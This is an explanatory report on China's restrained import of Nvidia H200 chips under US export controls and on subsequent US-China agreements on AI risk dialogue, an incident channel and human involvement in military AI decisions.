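China has already had to decide how much to rely on American AI technology. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced Nvidia chips since 2022. In 2025, after trade negotiations, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was not Nvidia's newest chip, but Chinese alternatives could not match it, and Chinese technology companies wanted it.

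The Chinese government let in very few of Nvidia's H200 chips. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that, according to the American commerce official Jeffrey Kessler, only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. The first deliveries under China's case-by-case import licences came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

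By early November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the withheld approval to concern about dependence on American technology. Several large internet companies had each obtained around 10,000 of the chips.

That caution soon looked sensible. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The next day Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

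Washington was only partly responsible for the lack of sales. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China could still buy the H200 under licence, but that there had been a "paucity of orders" as the Chinese tried to develop their own chips.

China's treatment of the H200 is only indirect evidence about how a trailing state might respond if asked to trade away AI capability. Washington was not asking China to give up any AI capability in return for the chips. Beijing also wants to build its own chip industry, so it would have had a reason to restrict imports even if it had trusted the United States completely.

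In July Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of the American chips for training models, but should favour Chinese chips for running them. That would let China use American chips where they were most valuable without depending on them for everyday services. A state behind in AI might likewise accept other offers of access while refusing to give up its own technology.

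China also distinguishes publicly between American restrictions and shared rules. When asked on 12 November about a Chinese university that had reportedly bought H200 chips despite the export controls, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed "overstretching of the concept of national security" by the United States, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

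Chinese officials have been much more receptive to talks on common dangers. RealClearWire noted in 2025 that a report from a Communist Party Central Committee meeting had listed AI as a potential risk alongside biohazards and natural disasters. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments. The governments would also speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026).

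Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, went a little further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This is the only one of these agreements that restricts what either country may do with AI.

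Both governments probably gave up little, since neither leader is likely to want a machine to start a war on its own. Bessent mentioned unspecified "other safeguards" but described no inspections. He also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The shared rule China has accepted does not restrict its chips, training runs or models, and the United States has not promised to slow down.
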